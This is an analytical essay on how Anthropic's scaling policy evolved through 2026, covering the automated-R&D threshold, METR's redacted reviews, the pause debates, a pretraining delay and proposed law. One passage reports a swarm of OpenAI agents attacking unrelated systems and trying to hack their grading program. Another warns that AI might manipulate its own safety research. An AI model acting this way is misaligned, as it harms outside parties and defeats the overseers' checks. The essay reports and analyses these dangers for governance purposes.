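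Comparing progress with the fastest past stretch probably makes the threshold harder to reach than comparing it with all of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic made this change on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in its next Risk Report. It said it did so because the old threshold had proved hard to apply, but the timing would worry anyone who suspects that companies move their thresholds as they approach them. But Anthropic declared four months later that the revised threshold had been met, which suggests that it did not rewrite the threshold simply to avoid meeting it.

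### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic published the next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products. Its most capable models were saturating its best tests of research tasks, so those tests could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

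Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Under the burden of proof in version 2.0 of the policy, that sentence would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that Anthropic was below the threshold. Under version 3.4, the test is whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so it could hold the same doubts and report that the threshold was not met.

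After reading the private version, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner and Brinsa report that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

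The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of ordinary progress over a year, or a yearly gain of 76 rather than 81 in the policy's illustration. METR's broader study of Anthropic's pace shows that no method available to either organization is that precise.

For that study, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The table applies these estimates to the policy's example.

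| Pace compared with normal | Gain in one year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Baseline in the policy's illustration |
| 1.3 | about 17 | Low end of METR's range |
| 1.9 | about 65 | METR's main benchmark estimate |
| 1.97 | about 76 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures |
| 2 | 81 | The threshold |
| 3 | 729 | High end of METR's range |

The estimate of 1.9 comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Public data would have been even less help, because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the results from released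 models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models ruled out that reading.

METR also had to judge how much of the speedup came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is close to the tenfold figure Cotra derived.

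Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, reasoning that the pace had doubled and that AI was probably most of the reason. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Her conclusion depends on whether the months before October 2025 are a fair baseline. METR warned that Anthropic may have been going through a slow stretch then, which would exaggerate the later increase, and version 3.4 requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress. Cotra could well be right, but a central estimate that the pace doubled from a possibly slow baseline does not establish that the threshold was crossed.

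Anthropic changed its position over the same two weeks, in successive versions of its share-sale filing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so readers of the filing learned of the decision before anyone who relied on the policy page.

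Acting on a forecast makes sense for this kind of threshold because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the evidence it stopped METR from publishing.

### What outside reviewers may see and say

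METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential details from helping rival developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa.

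The reason for the redactions is serious, since details of how Anthropic speeds up AI research could help everyone else speed up theirs. But outsiders need the same details to judge whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026 had different terms. METR (2026) discloses in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

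| Work by METR | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text; METR signed off on the final version |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
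| Study of acceleration, November | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR saw far more in November than in October, but could publish less of it. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know where they are relying on METR's word.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research done by AI. This would make it much harder for Anthropic to overlook a weak survey or a gap in its classifiers, but Amodei and McCandlish would still decide whether a threshold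 has been crossed and whether safeguards suffice.

### Whether a ceiling would have been easier to judge

In August, METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but disagreed about the threshold, so a limit on risk might seem easier to apply. Nobody would have had to argue over the difference between 1.97 and 2, because the danger does not jump when the pace reaches 2. Anthropic also would not have needed two revisions to define "doubling".

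However, they agreed only on the word "low". With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, they would have had to say whether the risk was below that figure, and they could not have determined that from the acceleration data. Someone would have to estimate the chances that faster research produces a model its makers cannot control, that they miss the problem, and that a catastrophe follows. METR's high estimate of the pace is a little over twice its low one. Karnofsky's range for the chance of a world run by misaligned AI was 10% to 90%, and it covered the problem as a whole rather than one company's models in one year.

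Working from expected harm is easier when the danger comes from people misusing a model than when it comes from automated research, which offers no comparable count of attackers and attempts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take this approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, partly because companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

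A ceiling on risk, though, would have required Anthropic to treat its uncertainty differently. Because the threshold was two and its estimate was 1.97, Anthropic could report that the threshold had not yet been crossed. Under a ceiling, it would have had to account for the chance that the true pace was closer to three, where a year brings nine times the gain that the threshold allows for, and show that the total risk was still acceptable.

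## Deciding whether to pause

Anthropic's old promise to hold back a model had an exception that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. ARC Evals had recommended a similar exception in 2023, but a company that used it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and take responsibility for continuing.

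Anthropic never used the exception. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it feared having to pause while less careful developers carried on, but it also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the promise until the situation arose. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 according to Williams and Freund, thought waiting would not obviously have been wrong but preferred to make the change early. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise without having to make the public admission of danger that ARC Evals had in mind.

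### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason for making a pause conditional is a collective action problem, in which no single party can bring about the result they would all prefer. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

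In its announcement, Anthropic also listed what had gone wrong with the old approach. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but developers have more powerful models by the time such a study ends. Meanwhile, politics in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

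A company acting alone might also be unable to reach the higher safety levels. RAND, an American research institute, describes its top standard for protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

Another justification, which Williams and Freund report, is that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This argument fits what happened in November 2026, when Anthropic, with no automatic pause at stake, told investors that it had met the automated R&D threshold. A critic can reply that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

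Karnofsky was blunter. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The only ways he saw to secure the models against state-backed thieves by then were to stop development, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either. He argued that in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and hire. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can write those circumstances down in advance.

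### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. When he asked them about an earlier, vaguer understanding that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art, they answered that the RSP, unlike that understanding, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold them to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent.

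Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions based on those promises. He also rejected the charge that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that this revision took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025.

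In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic has abandoned commitments, including the one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund are less critical and think the old commitments were always conditional.

Anthropic has the better case if only the policy's text counts. Every version allowed amendments, and the exception for rivals was published. But few people judge a promise by its written qualifications when the people who made it keep describing it as firm. The year of internal argument shows real resistance to the change, but the company still removed the promise before it had led to a long pause. That matters more than the wording in deciding how far to trust the next voluntary rule.

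### When stopping alone reduces the danger

The collective-action argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If three companies' models could all help a novice make a pathogen, one company withdrawing its model would achieve little, because attackers could switch to another. But all three companies can make this argument at once, and then none of them acts to reduce the total risk.

With loss of control, by contrast, each company's model is a separate source of danger. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe on their own. The total risk is about 3%, and it falls to about 2% if one company pauses. For the pause to leave the world no safer, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise by half, to about 1.5%. That could happen if they sped up to take the paused company's customers and staff, or if they had relied on its safety research.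 Anthropic's argument requires an effect of roughly this size, but the company has not published an estimate of it.

A leader's marginal risk also differs from a follower's. If no rival has a model as capable, an attacker has no equivalent to switch to, so the leader's marginal risk is close to its absolute risk.

Over the longer run, the value of a pause depends largely on whether other developers follow. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defended Anthropic by arguing that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The table adds two invented figures: a 95% chance if the others slow down too, and 78% if Anthropic pauses briefly, nobody follows and it resumes slightly behind.

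| What Anthropic does | Chance of a good outcome if others follow | If they do not | Chance of others following that makes it better than carrying on at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 95% | 60% | above 57% |
| Pauses briefly, then resumes | 95% | 78% | above 12% |

The second row is close to what the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving recommends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that a company stop its frontier training for a limited period, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start again if others do not join in. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attacked the idea that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving argues that this is the weakest form of the proposal.

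Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and the world may have to rely on the more careful companies. Even in that case, he expects moderate unilateral pauses to help on balance.

The defence of racing is weakest in its figures of 80% and 60%, because each company supplies its own. If three companies each rate themselves at 80% and the other two at 60%, none of them stops and at least two are wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks the careful company's plan to stay ahead for safety and the nationalist's plan to win are the same in practice, because both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". One reader of Karnofsky's defence made the related objection that caution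 describes how a developer behaves, so a careful company that matches a reckless one's speed is no longer careful in the respect that matters.

In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that rivals copy, not to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He says rivals copy it partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), noting that a company can also set an example from second place.

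### The duties to delay that remain

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated R&D threshold.

| Situation | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
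| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

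Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of one careful rival and one careless one. It has no duty under the first row because it lacks a clear lead, and none under the second because one rival is careless. Anthropic may then continue with whatever safeguards it has, even though a binding rule would matter most in this kind of race. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that this situation is the usual one.

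The conditions also require evidence that is hard to get. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do, so a conditional pause is harder to carry out than its supporters assume. Karnofsky concedes much of this, saying it is very hard to know the state of rivals' safeguards, or even of their unreleased models. He describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it did not commit to doing so.

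Even when Anthropic has no duty to pause, it must justify going ahead if it judges that the absolute risk from the whole industry's models is high and its decision relies partly on marginal risk. In its Risk Report, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision, what good comes from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The old exception had some of the same requirements.

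The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vote on reports that rely on marginal risk. This is the only point in the policy where anyone other than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can say no. But management writes the argument, so it has the first say on how large a role marginal risk plays. The vote is also on a report, which covers models already in use up to 30 days before publication, so the directors may be voting on a model that customers already have.

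### What crossing the automated R&D threshold brings

Under the old policy, the threshold for dramatically faster AI research would probably have forced Anthropic to decide whether to pause. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic generally understood that this threshold would require protecting the weights against state-backed theft, which he thought was impossible without a long pause. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026, and about nine months later it told investors that it had met the new threshold. The two thresholds are worded differently, but the old promise would very likely have become hard to keep in 2026.

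Under version 3.4, the most definite consequence is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. It must also ask for public comments within 30 days. The LTBT approves the reviewer, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Anthropic published its latest report on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

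The declaration also triggers the first row of the appendix, which covers models Anthropic will "imminently" develop. With rivals only months behind, the company can reasonably say it lacks clear evidence of a lead.

Otherwise Anthropic commits only to the plans it has already announced. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. Under them, even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Developers should also treat their own safety evidence with suspicion, since the AI may have done much of the research behind it and could have manipulated the results. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself, but it does not say that it will stop if it falls short.

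### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

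He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development.

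On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, mainly so that Anthropic could secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

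*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these steps would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a different method, capping the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the group's estimate for that cap.

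| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining put off by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
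| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year before the intelligence explosion, the point where AI rapidly improves itself |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The six-week delay slows progress so little because research continues in the meantime, so the postponed training run can start with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The model and Amodei can both be right, since a company can lose six weeks of commercial lead while the field as a whole loses a few days.

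The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time, as well as on its length. If Anthropic uses it to protect the weights from theft, the January run will be safer even if dangerous abilities arrive almost on schedule. But outsiders cannot tell how the time is being used. Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had, but his explanation of the delay does not define that standard, although the 2023 policy required a definition before training could resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a false claim this public.

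The RSP does not appear to have required any of these steps. Version 3.4 requires delay only in the first two situations in the appendix, and Amodei invoked neither. He described the delay as proactive, said no safety or security incident had prompted it, and called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". The waiting period and the embedded evaluators go beyond anything in the policy.

So Anthropic chose to pause alone, though it had told the public in February that it could not promise to do so. This is consistent with Karnofsky's position, because he objected to committing to a pause in advance rather than to pausing. It seems to weaken the stronger claim that a careful company can't risk stopping while others race, at least for a pause of six weeks. OpenAI's slowdown may have made the choice easier, since a commenter on the same post says safety problems delayed OpenAI by about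 as long in the autumn.

Amodei still calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This commitment is also conditional, but it depends on a change in the company's own beliefs.

### Putting the rule into law

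Anthropic would not bind itself to block its own models, but Amodei wants governments to have the power to do so. He was already asking for this in June (Wheatley, 2026). In the November essay, he proposes that a government be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. He also favours a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successors. The period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.

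Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier has the same structure as the early RSP. If a model reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in its developer's safety and security, the government would block its training or deployment. The rule would apply to every company subject to the law, so a company that complied would no longer give an advantage to domestic rivals that did not. It would not bind developers in China, which is why he also wants international coordination and continued limits on chip exports.

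Anthropic has been less consistent about how far such a law should reach. In October, the press obtained a confidential draft of the company's proposed bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would cover much smaller disasters than the company's first policy did. But it would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. By late November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

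The European Union already has a milder rule than the one Amodei proposes. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, a developer may proceed only if it determines that its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer makes the first judgment, whereas Amodei's proposal would let an agency overrule the developer.

An agency would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic and METR faced when they tried to decide whether research had doubled in speed. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about which models to block while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap computing power, which an auditor can measure. He still supports giving governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
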